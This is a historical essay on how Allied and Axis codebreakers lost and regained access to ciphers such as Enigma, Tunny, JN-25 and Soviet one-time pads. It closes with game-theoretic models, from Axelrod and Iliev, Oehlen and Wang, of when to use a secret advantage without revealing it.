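Hut 8 broke Shark on 90 of the 112 days to 30 June. The method depended on U-boats finding convoys, so codebreakers had little to work with on days with few sightings.

Accumulated skill was probably only part of the reason Hut 8 recovered faster in 1943 than in 1942. The navy replaced the weather codebook in both years, and Hut 8 needed more than ten months to recover the first time and nine days the second. It had certainly learned something in between, notably that U-boats left Beta in neutral for weather reports. But it also had access to far more machines, since Bletchley had about 60 standard bombes by May 1943, compared with 12 working in December 1941. It also had the short signal book, which a boarding party had taken from U-559 along with the weather codebook. Without the signal book, the March blackout might have continued at least until Bletchley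 had bombes designed for four rotors.

### Four-rotor bombes

A four-rotor bombe searched all 456,976 positions (26 × 17,576) in one run, so codebreakers could use a crib from an ordinary message without knowing the Beta rotor's position.

British four-rotor bombes entered service in June 1943 and American ones in August. Results were poor at first, and some July and August keys took up to 26 days to solve. A convoy could cross the Atlantic in less time, so keys solved that late could not help steer it around U-boats. But from September, Hut 8 generally had the key within 24 hours. By mid-November the US Navy was running 50 four-rotor bombes and had installed another 30, and at the end of the year its codebreakers took over the work on Shark.

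The new machines were also useful against other targets. Hut 6 sent jobs on Orange, an SS key, to the American naval bombes, though it often had to wait for them. For the first time since the M4 appeared, access to Shark did not depend on the Germans keeping their machines compatible, although the codebreakers still needed a crib.

### The rewirable reflector, 1944

All the bombes used so far relied on a known reflector. On 1 January 1944 the German air force introduced one that an operator could rewire with small plugs. It had 24 sockets for 12 wires, and one further connection that never changed. The first wire can run from any socket to one of 23 others, the next has 21 choices, and so on. Ostwald and Weierud (2016), in *History and Modern Cryptanalysis of Enigma's Pluggable Reflector*, give the total:

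23 × 21 × 19 × … × 3 × 1 = 316,234,143,225 possible wirings

Bletchley had the first wiring by 2 January because the air force had introduced the new reflector only in part. Stations with it still had to exchange messages with stations without it, so both used the same rotor order, rings and plugboard. Hut 6 could solve the day's key from messages sent with the old reflector, which left only the new wiring unknown. If Hut 6 also had a crib, it could find one wire from each letter of the crib. A codebreaker traced the plain letter through the plugboard and rotors to a contact on the reflector, did the same with the cipher letter, and knew that a wire joined the two contacts. A few dozen letters were enough to find all 13 connections. When some messages stopped making sense on 11 January, the codebreakers realised that the wiring could change. They found seven different wirings by the beginning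 of March.

According to Crypto Museum's *Umkehrwalze D*, the key sheets gave a new reflector wiring only about every ten days because operators had to take part of the machine apart to rewire it and disliked doing so. Mixing old and new reflectors also confused the Germans. British listeners sometimes overheard operators arguing about it, which gave the codebreakers more clues.

The air force repeated the mistake in July with the Enigma Uhr (clock), a device that replaced the plugboard's cables. Some stations had the device and others did not, but they shared a daily key. The Uhr came without warning, yet Bletchley broke it within days, according to Crypto Museum. That spring the Germans had also begun changing plugboard connections three times a day, but they gave up in June because operators made so many errors.

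Ostwald and Weierud quote a post-war report by the US Army's codebreaking agency, which concluded that if every Enigma user had received the new reflector at once, the Allies would have managed only a "trickle" of solutions. Too few decrypts would have remained to supply the next day's cribs, so "even the trickle would have eventually vanished". The Germans had had time to equip every user. Enigma's manufacturer was already offering a rewirable reflector in 1929, and the armed forces ordered more than 11,000 in 1940, but it took almost four years to put any into service. Ostwald and Weierud suspect that disagreement and a lack of drive among those responsible held back the development of German ciphers generally.

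The Allies used the delay and the partial introduction to build machines for the harder problem, where the rest of the key was also unknown. Giant, an early British machine, took three to four weeks per job. Duenna, which the US Navy introduced in August 1944, took about a day. Even modern computers have trouble without a crib. Ostwald and Weierud could not read the 224-letter second part of a German air force message from March 1945, even with software that can normally solve an Enigma message of about 50 letters. They succeeded only after finding Bletchley's decrypt of the first part. Using it as a crib, they searched 351,520 rotor settings with 602 plugboard guesses for each, nearly 212 million cases in all, and recovered the reflector's wiring along with the key.

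### Tunny, 1944

Tunny was the British name for a cipher machine that the German High Command used for teleprinter messages to its army groups. It had 12 wheels, each with a ring of pins that the operator could set in one of two positions. To read a message, codebreakers had to know the pin pattern on every wheel and the wheels' starting positions. The patterns were harder to find. While they changed only once a month, finding them once made all that month's messages on the same link much easier to solve.

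In the summer of 1944 the Germans began changing all the wheel patterns every day. This gave codebreakers about 30 hard problems a month on each link instead of one, and there were 26 links by D-Day. As with the extra rotors Poland had faced, the difficulty was mainly the amount of work, but this time Bletchley could expand. It had built the electronic Colossus machines to find the wheels' starting positions, and its staff learned to use them on the patterns too. An American codebreaker at Bletchley reported that they deciphered more than five million letters of Tunny traffic in March 1945.

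They did this with increasingly inexperienced staff. The Newmanry was the section that attacked Tunny by machine. According to *General Report on Tunny*, an internal history, 12 of the 13 cryptographers who joined it between June 1943 and July 1944 had worked on ciphers before. Only three of the 16 who joined later had, and six of those 16 were under 20. People worked with different colleagues each week and took turns at research and routine jobs, which kept everyone familiar with the latest methods. This is some of the best evidence that codebreakers' skill could outlast their access to a cipher, since the section was teaching beginners its methods while the Germans replaced the wheel patterns every day.

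### Losing one cipher through another

Codebreakers could also lose some of their access to a cipher when the Germans changed something else. Orange, the SS key that Hut 6 attacked with borrowed American bombes, carried administrative messages, including some about the concentration camps. Each morning the camps also reported their prisoner numbers to Berlin in a simple figure code. In April 1942 Hut 6 discovered that the SS took the ten letters of this code from the first five pairs on the day's Orange plugboard, so solving the figure code revealed half the plugboard. From May 1942 to January 1943, Hut 6 broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month. Then the SS moved the reports from radio to landlines, and although Orange itself had not changed, the average fell to seven days a month over the next seven months.

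The police key Roulette shows the same dependence. Hut 6 usually broke it with the help of Bletchley's police section, which spotted messages that the police had also sent in a hand cipher. In September 1944 the police adopted a better hand cipher, and the number of days on which Hut 6 broke Roulette fell from 12 in August to two in September, one in October and none in November. It rose to seven in December, after colleagues outside Hut 6 had largely mastered the new hand cipher. Roulette's operators also hid addresses and signatures in the middle of their messages, where Hut 6 could rarely use them as cribs. *The History of Hut 6* cites this as an example of "how easily the Germans could have defeated cribbery" if they had been thorough, and notes that all cribs eventually stop working.

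### What carried over

| Change | What stopped working | Length of blackout | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1938: operators choose their own starting positions | Polish card catalogue | Less than three months | Zygalski's sheets and the bomba |
| December 1938: two more Enigma rotors | Too few sheets and bombas for 60 rotor orders | 13 months, apart from a few messages | Sheets made in Britain |
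| May 1940: message key typed only once | Zygalski's sheets | A few weeks | Operators' mistakes, then the bombe |
| 27 May 1942: new cipher for JN-25 | Lists of recovered numbers | Beyond the Battle of Midway | Rebuilding the lists |
| 10 March 1943: third weather codebook | Weather cribs for Shark | Nine days | Sighting reports and captured codebooks |
| January 1944: rewirable reflector | Bombes that relied on a known reflector | One day for the first wiring | Keys shared with the old reflector, later Duenna |
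| Summer 1944: daily Tunny wheel patterns | Reuse of a month's patterns | No lasting blackout | Colossus and a larger staff |

What codebreakers had learned carried over best when it concerned something the enemy had not changed. Rejewski's knowledge of the rotors remained useful after every change of key, and Hut 8's discovery about Beta remained useful after a change of codebook. The Americans lost much more when the Japanese navy replaced the books behind JN-25, because much of what they knew was the contents of those books.

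This also means that some of what looks like accumulating skill was the enemy's failure to change enough at once. The SD kept an old procedure, the U-boats kept the Beta rotor in its neutral position, and the German air force shared keys between old and new equipment. There was usually a practical reason, since a large organisation cannot re-equip every station overnight and its stations must communicate in the meantime. Less experienced codebreakers might have missed these openings, but experience could not create them, nor could it ensure that a boarding party captured a codebook.

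Hut 6 did not always keep pace with the changes. According to *The History of Hut 6*, the number of daily keys it broke in a month rose from 79 at one point in 1941 to 945 in the summer of 1944, then fell to 478 in the last months of the war, even though it had more experience and more machines by then than at any earlier time. In the summer of 1944 it completed between 12,000 and 15,000 jobs a month on the standard bombes, or roughly 15 for every key broken. By early 1945 it was completing more than 20,000 a month, at least 40 for every key. These figures do not measure the effect of the new security measures alone, because the collapse of the German forces also disrupted their radio networks in those months.

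## Which changes ended an advantage for good?

Codebreakers were eventually able to read Enigma, JN-25 and Tunny again after most of the changes to them. Four other changes, between 1927 and 1948, did more lasting damage. Each time, the cipher's owner had learned, or probably learned, that someone else was reading it.

### The telegrams of 1927

On 12 May 1927 British police searched Soviet House in London, the offices of the Soviet trade delegation and of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, for a missing secret British document. They did not find it but found other papers. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, also had stronger evidence, telegrams between Moscow and its diplomats. He read several to the House of Commons on 24 May, according to Hansard (1927), the record of debates in Parliament. In one, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London doubted that there would be a raid on his embassy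 but suggested that it stop posting certain documents for a while. While reading another, Baldwin remarked that a word was missing, as often happens when codebreakers have only partly solved a telegram.

Baldwin was using the telegrams to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, and members of the opposition asked to see the evidence. David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, wanted him to print the full text of the documents he had quoted, with their headings. The government then published intercepted telegrams in an official paper. The Soviet chargé d'affaires denied that his embassy had sent or received any such messages, but Moscow switched to one-time pads, which nobody can break if the operators use them correctly. For that reason the publication "proved counter-productive", according to the University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927*.

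Britain could still read some Soviet traffic. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1995) describes attacks on Soviet military systems throughout the 1930s, mainly on the messages of the Comintern, the Moscow-based organisation of communist parties. In 1931 the US Navy and then the US Army failed to solve some 3,000 cables from Amtorg, a Soviet trading company in New York, and the Army's team doubted that anyone could solve a Soviet code. Johnson thinks they were wrong, because one-time pads did not protect everything that Moscow and its agents sent.

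### Why no skill can break a one-time pad

A one-time pad is a list of random numbers. The sender and the receiver have the only two copies, use each number once and then destroy the page. The Soviet system worked like JN-25, except that it used pad numbers instead of the additives that the Japanese navy reused.

Suppose that a codebreaker intercepts the group 93584. If the number on the pad was 65370, the code group was 38214. If it was 42567, the code group was 51027. For each of the 100,000 possible code groups there is exactly one pad number that would produce 93584, and on a random pad all of these numbers are equally likely. So for any code group:

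chance of the code group, given 93584 = its chance beforehand × (1/100,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = its chance beforehand

The first fraction is the chance that the pad contained the one number that turns this code group into 93584. The second is the overall chance of seeing 93584. They cancel, so the codebreaker knows no more about the message than before intercepting it. Faster machines do not help, because every possible text of the right length fits some pad and the codebreaker cannot tell which pad was used.

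Cribs do not help against a one-time pad either. A correct guess at part of an Enigma message could give Hut 8 the day's key, and with it many other messages, but with a one-time pad it gives only the pad numbers under the guessed words, which have no connection with the numbers that follow. An eavesdropper can still see who is sending, when, and roughly how much, and a spy can still photograph the pad.

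The drawback is that it needs so many numbers. A navy that sent 1,000 messages a day, each 100 groups long, would use 100,000 numbers daily, more than three times as many as were in the whole JN-25 additive book, and every station that had to read the messages would need matching copies. A courier can supply an embassy that exchanges a few telegrams with one ministry, but supplying a fleet at sea would be very difficult.

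### The American attaché in Cairo

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, radioed Washington detailed reports on the British army in North Africa. In the autumn of 1941, an Italian undercover unit opened a safe in the American embassy in Rome, photographed the codebook Fellers used and put it back. Italy shared it with Germany, and the Axis read his reports for six months and 11 days, by HistoryNet's count. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel called them his good source. *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, an account by the German codebreaker Flicke, describes one message about planned British raids on Rommel's airfields. It was sent from Cairo at about eight in the morning, and Rommel had the contents by half past eleven.

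Britain discovered the leak by reading German messages. From April 1942 Bletchley Park decrypted reports that cited a "good source" with inside knowledge of British plans. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* describes how Margaret Storey, a 24-year-old analyst there, searched Axis messages for signs of leaks and at first suspected a German agent. A message deciphered on 10 June called British training inferior "according to American ideas", which pointed to an American. William Friedman, who ran the US Army's codebreaking service, replied that the attaché's code had already been replaced and that enemy agents were the more likely explanation. He was mistaken, because Fellers was still using the old code.

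Washington confirmed the leak by 16 June. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Churchill he had asked for a new code, and that if the leak continued after the change, there must be a traitor in Cairo. The War Department wrote the order to Fellers the next day, but the commercial radio company failed to send it, and a week passed.

New Lines Magazine dates the end of the source to 24 or 25 June, because the Italian army's chief of staff knew of an American plan to send an armoured division to Egypt but not that Washington had dropped it. Flicke gives 29 June and blames a German radio play broadcast two days earlier that portrayed the attaché and his reports. The earlier date is more convincing, since it agrees with the memoirs of Cesare Amè, the head of Italian military intelligence, and Washington had decided on the change well before the play.

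According to Flicke, the new system "defied all our efforts at solution". Italy may have gone on reading some messages, because Amè remembered that intercepts after 25 June still contained interesting observations, though they no longer gave a broad view of the enemy's position. Nobody could repeat the burglary, because Italy and the United States were now at war and the United States had no working embassy in Rome.

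Rommel attacked at El Alamein on 1 July without his source, and his infantry ran into a South African division he did not know was there. How much this mattered is uncertain. He had invaded Egypt with only 44 tanks left and a very long supply line. In its notes to Flicke's article, the CIA warns that Flicke exaggerates the influence of intercepted messages, and says Rommel failed mainly because the German High Command was unwilling to give him enough tanks and guns.

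### Naval Cypher No. 3

In February 1942, the month Hut 8 lost the ability to read Shark, the German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, broke Naval Cypher No. 3. Britain, the United States and Canada used this cipher, a codebook with additives, to coordinate Atlantic convoys. By December the B-Dienst was reading 80 percent of the messages, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, though only about a tenth of them soon enough for the U-boats to act on.

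The British were slow to respond. Bletchley knew by August 1942 that the Germans had penetrated the cipher, The Independent reports, but the Admiralty kept using it until June 1943. Precautions added on 15 December 1942 shut the B-Dienst out only until February 1943. After that, the Germans sometimes read orders to convoys 10 or 20 hours before the ships carried them out.

As with the Fellers leak, the proof came from the enemy's own messages. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, part of a US Navy history, dates the first American fears of a compromise to February 1943 and the proof, which concerned convoy HX 237, to May. The Shark blackout had probably hidden earlier evidence, because for most of 1942 Bletchley could not read the messages in which U-boat headquarters passed on what the B-Dienst had learned.

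On 10 June 1943 the Allies replaced the cipher the B-Dienst had been reading with Naval Cypher No. 5. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, another chapter of American naval history, lists evidence from October and November 1943 that the Germans had broken No. 5 as well. The Naval Historical Society of Australia is therefore too generous in considering British signals secure from June 1943 on. The B-Dienst had lost the old cipher for good but had kept the skill to attack another of the same kind, as it had after Britain replaced its naval codes in August 1940.

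The Allies finally defeated the B-Dienst by changing from codebooks to cipher machines. It never broke Typex, the British machine, or the US Navy's machines. Typex was developed from the commercial Enigma, so its basic design was not immune to attack, and the Germans may have failed as much because of their own limits as because of the machine. The German navy still had a reasonably clear picture of the convoys at all times, according to *German Intelligence on Allied Convoys in the Atlantic*, though its knowledge of their routes varied in accuracy.

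### Black Friday

After the Second World War, American and British codebreakers turned to the Soviet Union, and by 1948 they were reading messages of its armed forces, police and industry. Hatch and Benson (2000), in *The Korean War*, a history for the NSA, judge that this compared well with the successes against Germany and Japan. But over several months in 1948, all the cipher systems they had been reading became unreadable. American codebreakers called this loss Black Friday.

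In August they had intercepted an order from the chief of the Soviet general staff to send encrypted messages only by landline. The radio links went off the air one by one and returned with different systems and procedures. PuzzCulture's *Puzzle History*, which draws on Stephen Budiansky's book *Code Warriors*, adds that from 1 November dummy messages replaced the real ones on military, naval and police radio, and that real traffic began to return only the next spring. The landlines were as damaging as the new ciphers, because codebreakers can at least work on a difficult cipher text if they have it, and listening stations can't pick up messages sent over buried cables.

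Nobody has established how Moscow learned of the danger. NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995) describes a shift in explanations from ordinary improvements in Soviet security towards espionage. The main suspect is William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist in the US Army's codebreaking agency, whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in 1934. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* concludes only that he "probably" gave the warning. The government never charged him with spying, though he spent a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury. The Soviet Union may also have learned about its weaknesses from captured German codebreakers, or from Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer spying for Moscow.

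The codebreakers had still not recovered when the Korean War began in June 1950, and Hatch and Benson call the blackout "perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in U.S. history". But it does not explain why the North Korean invasion took the United States by surprise. American codebreakers had the equivalent of two people working on North Korea and a backlog of about 200 intercepted North Korean messages. The NSA mentions later successes against Soviet traffic, but the details remain secret, so public records don't show how much of the loss was permanent.

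In the meantime, the Americans read what the Soviet Union did not encrypt. Soviet ministries, research centres and factories exchanged large numbers of telegrams in plain Russian. During 1948, according to the NSA, the number of staff working on Russian-language material rose by 131 percent while the number of codebreakers fell by 5 percent. The telegrams contained useful information about Soviet industry, but reading them did not restore access to the ciphers.

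### Old messages and the Venona project

The changes of 1948 protected only what the Soviet Union sent from then on. During the war, cable companies in New York had given the US Army copies of most Soviet telegrams that they carried, and these were still in the Army's files. (Governments may store encrypted data today for the same reason, in the hope of reading it later.)

In 1943 the Army began a secret attack on this Soviet traffic, which became known as Venona. The operators had used one-time pads, so the attack could work only if some pads had been used more than once. Lieutenant Richard Hallock had his section put the beginnings and endings of about 5,000 messages on punched cards and search for signs that any two shared a pad. They found the first such pair in October. In 1941 the Soviet pad factory had made duplicate sets of some pads, presumably because it could not keep up with demand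 during the German advance. It sent the duplicates to organisations far apart, which did not know they had the same numbers.

Reusing a page destroys its protection because it lets codebreakers test their guesses. As with JN-25, subtracting one sent group from the other cancels the shared number and leaves the difference between the two code groups. A guess at one code group therefore determines the other, and the guess is more likely to be right if that second group makes sense in its own message and wherever else it appears. But the codebreakers never found more than two messages that shared a page, so they had far less to compare than with JN-25.

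They also had to reconstruct the codebook. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner made a major break by using the code groups for "spell" and "end spell", which operators put around names and foreign words that were not in the book. That month he read part of a message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. According to Johnson, other sources later helped him. A Soviet cipher clerk who had defected in Canada explained how the codebooks worked. Finland had taken partly burned codebooks from a Soviet consulate in 1941, and copies eventually reached Gardner. The FBI had burgled Amtorg in 1944 and found plain texts with their enciphered versions.

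Even so, each translation took about a year of one person's work. In 1948 Gardner's team read a message from 1944 that quoted a report by Klaus Fuchs, a British atomic scientist, which helped expose him as a Soviet spy. Philby could watch the project's progress as Britain's liaison officer, but a new cipher could not protect telegrams already sent. He could only warn the people whom the old messages endangered. One was Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, who fled to Moscow in 1951. The readable messages about spies in the United States all dated from 1946 or earlier, and American codebreakers kept working through the collection until 1980.

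Venona recovered some of the access to Soviet messages that Britain had lost in 1927, but only because the Soviet Union had misused its one-time pads. Messages encrypted with correctly used pads still cannot be read.

### What made a loss permanent

A warning helped the owner of a cipher only if the people in charge believed it and understood what was wrong. In August 1943 German military intelligence passed on a report from Switzerland that the Americans were reading all orders to U-boats. The navy's cipher security staff considered this impossible and accepted only that the enemy might have captured a list of keys. They told operators to alter the settings with a keyword, which changed the rotor numbers, rings and plugboard letters by fixed amounts. Anyone with the original key had to try only 208 combinations (eight rotor orders × 26 plugboard arrangements). Hut 8 found keys with cribs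 and bombes, so it could solve an altered key like any other. Baldwin's speech, by contrast, left Moscow in no doubt that Britain was reading its telegrams.

Codebreakers could usually recover from a partial change. Fellers's code had two layers, a codebook and tables that disguised its groups. When the tables changed, the Germans could solve the new ones because they had the codebook and his reports followed a standard form. They failed only when he received an entirely different system. The Admiralty's precautions of December 1942 worked for about two months, for much the same reason. But even a complete change could fail. Naval Cypher No. 5 was an entirely new cipher, and the B-Dienst broke it within months.

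The usefulness of a surviving crib depended on the type of cipher. Convoy orders were probably as predictable under No. 5 as under No. 3, and each correct guess could reveal an additive that operators would use again. With a one-time pad, the same guess would have revealed nothing about any other message.

The most important difference was whether the owner of the codes had a secure system and could supply it to everyone who needed it. Britain used a book cipher for the convoys because the US Navy refused in 1941 to share its cipher machine, and at the end of that year the American armed forces had only about 120 of their best machines. The Soviet Union had a perfectly secure system from the late 1920s, but it had to keep printing new one-time pads, and in 1941 it failed to print enough.

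## How can a secret be used without provoking the change that ends it?

Stanley Baldwin read Soviet telegrams to Parliament in 1927 to strengthen his case against Moscow, and Britain lost the ability to read later ones. The codebreakers could have kept reading if he had said nothing, but he would have had to argue without his best evidence. Anyone with a secret advantage faces a similar choice, because an unused secret is worth nothing and each use may give it away.

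In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, treated the use of broken codes, spies, double agents, new weapons and sudden changes of routine as a single problem. All of them can surprise an opponent, but surprise usually risks revealing how it was done. Axelrod concluded that the owner should hold the secret back until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use it.

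He illustrates this with a dice game in which the player decides in advance what is the lowest roll worth accepting.

| Lowest roll accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | $7.00 | $7.80 | $8.25 | $8.00 | $6.00 | −$3.00 |

These figures match a game that pays three times the final roll and charges an average of $3.50 per roll. A player who holds out for a 6 needs six rolls on average, so he wins $18 but pays $21, for an average loss of $3. A player who stops at any roll of 3 or higher wins only $13.50 on average, but he needs just 1.5 rolls and pays $5.25, for an average gain of $8.25.

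Axelrod also notes that a famous wartime example is disputed. Anthony Cave Brown's book *Bodyguard of Lies* claims that Britain had a warning from decrypts that German bombers would attack Coventry in 1940, but let the attack happen to protect the source. The historians Michael Howard and David Kahn reject the story.

### The value of a secret that may survive

The dice game ends when the player accepts a roll, but a real secret may survive being used. Bletchley Park could reroute a convoy because of a decrypt and still read the next day's messages. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) extends the model to secrets that can survive use. The paper is about software vulnerabilities, but its formula applies to any secret resource that a rival might discover or disable.

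They describe such a resource by two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work if the owner does not. A period might be a year. The other symbols are:

- *s*, the stakes at a given time. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
- *T*, the threshold, or the lowest stakes at which the owner will use the resource.
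- Pr(*s* ≥ *T*), the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in any period.
- *G*(*T*), the average gain on the occasions when the owner uses it.
- *w*, the discount rate, or how much a gain next period is worth compared with the same gain now.
- *V*, the total value of having the resource.

If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner collects *G*(*T*) and keeps the resource with probability *S*. If they don't, he collects nothing and keeps it with probability *P*. So the value today is

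*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose that the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and that *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4. An owner with a threshold of 3 uses the resource on four rolls out of six, with an average gain of 4.5:

*V* = (2/3 × 4.5) / [(1 − 0.72) + 2/3 × 0.36] = 3 / 0.52 = 5.77

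The same calculation for every threshold gives:

| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain when used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 2.94 |

The owner should wait for stakes of at least 3. But a threshold of 2 is worth almost as much, so an owner who can't tell stakes of 2 from stakes of 3 loses very little by guessing wrong. In this example, setting the threshold too high is much worse than setting it too low. Waiting for a 6 loses about half the value, because the resource has only an even chance of still working when the first 6 arrives.

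### Why Persistence favours waiting and Stealth favours use

Using the resource once lowers its chance of surviving the year from *P* to *S*, which reduces the owner's expected future value by *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. In the example, this loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so using the resource is worthwhile when the stakes are 3 but not quite when they are 2.

High Persistence gives the owner more to lose by using the secret today, because an unused secret would almost certainly still be there next year. High Stealth reduces that expected loss, because using the secret adds little to the danger that it will be lost. Both make the secret more valuable, but changing one at a time in the formula shows that higher Persistence favors waiting, while higher Stealth favors using the secret sooner.

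| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 5.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 4 | 6.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.46 |

A rival that replaces its codebooks on a fixed schedule, whether or not it suspects they have been broken, lowers both Persistence and Stealth. This narrows the gap between them, so the owner of the secret has less reason to wait before using it.

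The best policy also depends on how widely the stakes vary. If the six faces of the die stand for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy in the original example is to wait for a roll of at least 4, worth 8, instead of a 3. International politics is probably closer to this version, since a few crises matter far more than everything else. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn governments not to judge their own vulnerability by quiet years, because a rival may be saving its best resources for a crisis.

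The model has been applied to several real cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet depended on four unknown software flaws, and anyone who found and fixed one of them might have stopped it, so its Persistence was probably low. Its Stealth was high, because its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Low Persistence and high Stealth both favour early use, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could.

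China's hold on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, was the opposite case. In 2010 China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports, and other countries willingly closed their own mines and bought the cheaper Chinese product. That September, China halted its exports after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China had wasted a resource with high Persistence and low Stealth on a minor dispute. Their verdict now looks premature, because China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 and some carmakers abroad had to stop production lines. Importers had known about their dependence for 15 years, but building mines and refineries takes much longer than changing a cipher.

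Such cases are a weak test of the model because nobody measured Stealth or Persistence beforehand, and if both values can be chosen after the event, the model can explain almost any timing. For example, Axelrod and Iliev ask why cyber espionage by the Chinese army, which China denies, went on at a time of ordinary stakes. They suggest that China expected either low Persistence or high Stealth.

### Stakes and losses

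In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin call the model an excellent start but object to how it treats stakes. They consider the term too vague to use, since politicians in a tense situation will regard every decision as high-stakes. They would also merge stakes with gains, because higher stakes presumably mean higher gains. Finally, they object that each roll of the model's die is independent, whereas tomorrow's stakes in a real crisis depend on today's.

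They also complain that the model leaves out losses. When Germany learned of the alleged American tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, the United States lost a source and its relations with an ally suffered. A model that counts only gains may encourage governments to use such resources early and often. Axelrod and Iliev do say that *G*(*T*) should include losses, but in their worked example it is just the average of the stakes.

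Paulson and Griffin propose a formula in which discovery has a cost. If the gain *G* and the loss *L* (a negative number) are the same every year, using the resource immediately is worth

*V* = *G* + the sum over later years *k* of *w*ᵏ[*S*ᵏ*G* + (1 − *S*ᵏ)*L*]

After *k* years, the resource is still secret with probability *S*ᵏ and brings in *G* that year. Otherwise, the rival has found it and the owner loses *L* that year. If *S* = 0.8, *G* = 5 and each year is weighted *w* = 0.9 times as much as the one before, the gains total 17.9. A loss of 2 a year after discovery reduces the net total to 5, and a loss of 3 a year makes it negative.

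If gains and losses are constant, the best choice is to use the resource at once or never, since waiting only gives it time to expire. If gains rise and fall at random, waiting can be better. But someone still has to estimate the loss, which is probably no easier than estimating the stakes. Both models also assume that the resource does not improve with use, which may fit a software flaw better than a lead in AI.

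### A rival that watches the results

In both models Stealth is a fixed number, but Britain could affect the chance of discovery by how often and how obviously it acted on decrypts. The German navy could draw conclusions from what happened at sea. *Enigma* (Oehlen 2025), an economics paper from Stockholm University, models this interaction as a game.

The game has two periods. In the first, the Allies choose *s*, the number of merchant ships to save or U-boats to sink. Their payoff is *s* − *s*²/(2*θ*), where *θ* is their capacity, so if the future did not matter, they would choose *s* = *θ*. Capacity is high (*θ*H) if they can read Enigma and low (*θ*L) if they can't, and the Germans don't know which. The Germans see only *s* plus or minus a random amount of up to *φ*/2, which represents weather, breakdowns and luck. They then decide whether to pay for better encryption, which would reduce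 the Allies to low capacity in the second period.

Oehlen assumes that an upgrade is too expensive to buy on mere suspicion but worth buying if the Germans are certain. They therefore upgrade only when the result is better than the Allies could have achieved without Enigma, even with the best of luck. Knowing this, Allies who can read Enigma choose

*s* = *θ*H × [1 − *β*(*θ*H − *θ*L)/(2*φ*)]

where *β* is the weight of the second period compared with the first. Suppose that *θ*H = 10, *θ*L = 4, *φ* = 12 and *β* = 0.8. The formula gives 8. By aiming for 8 instead of 10, the Allies cut the chance of an upgrade from a half to a third.

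The model makes three predictions:

- Restraint falls as the results become noisier. Doubling *φ* to 24 raises the Allies' choice from 8 to 9. Oehlen argues that the German navy kept close track of its own U-boats but knew little about Allied merchant shipping, so it was safer to save a ship than to sink a U-boat.
- Restraint falls over time. Halving *β* to 0.4 also raises the choice to 9. As the end of the war approached, there was less future in which to use the secret.
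- Restraint rises with the value of keeping the secret. Britain depended on Atlantic supplies more than the United States did, so the British should have been more careful.

Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, studies a longer game, in which the rival keeps playing until the owner's success rate looks too high to be luck. Suppose the rival quits once it estimates that rate at more than one in four. To keep it playing, the owner must deliberately fail three times for every success. When his rate is at the limit, he can either take one more success and end the game, or fail three times and then take two. If a gain in the next round is worth *δ* times a gain now, failing is better when *δ*³ + *δ*⁴ is more than 1. With *δ* = 0.9 the sum is 1.39, so he should fail. Against a rival who tolerates only one success in ten, he would have to fail nine times, and *δ*⁹ + *δ*¹⁰ is only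 0.74, so he should take the immediate gain even though it ends the secret's usefulness.

Pretence therefore loses more than it gains against a very wary rival. Wang admits that the rival in this game is unrealistically simple. A real one might notice a regular pattern of three failures and a success.

### What happened after a U-boat gave its position

To test his predictions, Oehlen collected 43,272 decrypts of U-boat messages from the British National Archives and matched them with the records of 676 U-boats. A computer program read the scans and identified which boat each message concerned, when Bletchley passed it on, and whether it gave a position. In a sample of 100 that he checked by hand, the program found 42 of the 47 position reports and correctly identified 82 of 94 U-boats. It also made six false identifications, four of them because it mistook the verb "will" for the name of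 Josef Will, a U-boat commander.

Oehlen then used an event study, which compares a group affected by an event with a similar unaffected group, before and after the event. Here the event was a decrypt that revealed a U-boat's position. The comparison group was other U-boats on patrol whose positions no decrypt had revealed that day or in the previous five days. He followed both groups from five days before the event to five days after it.

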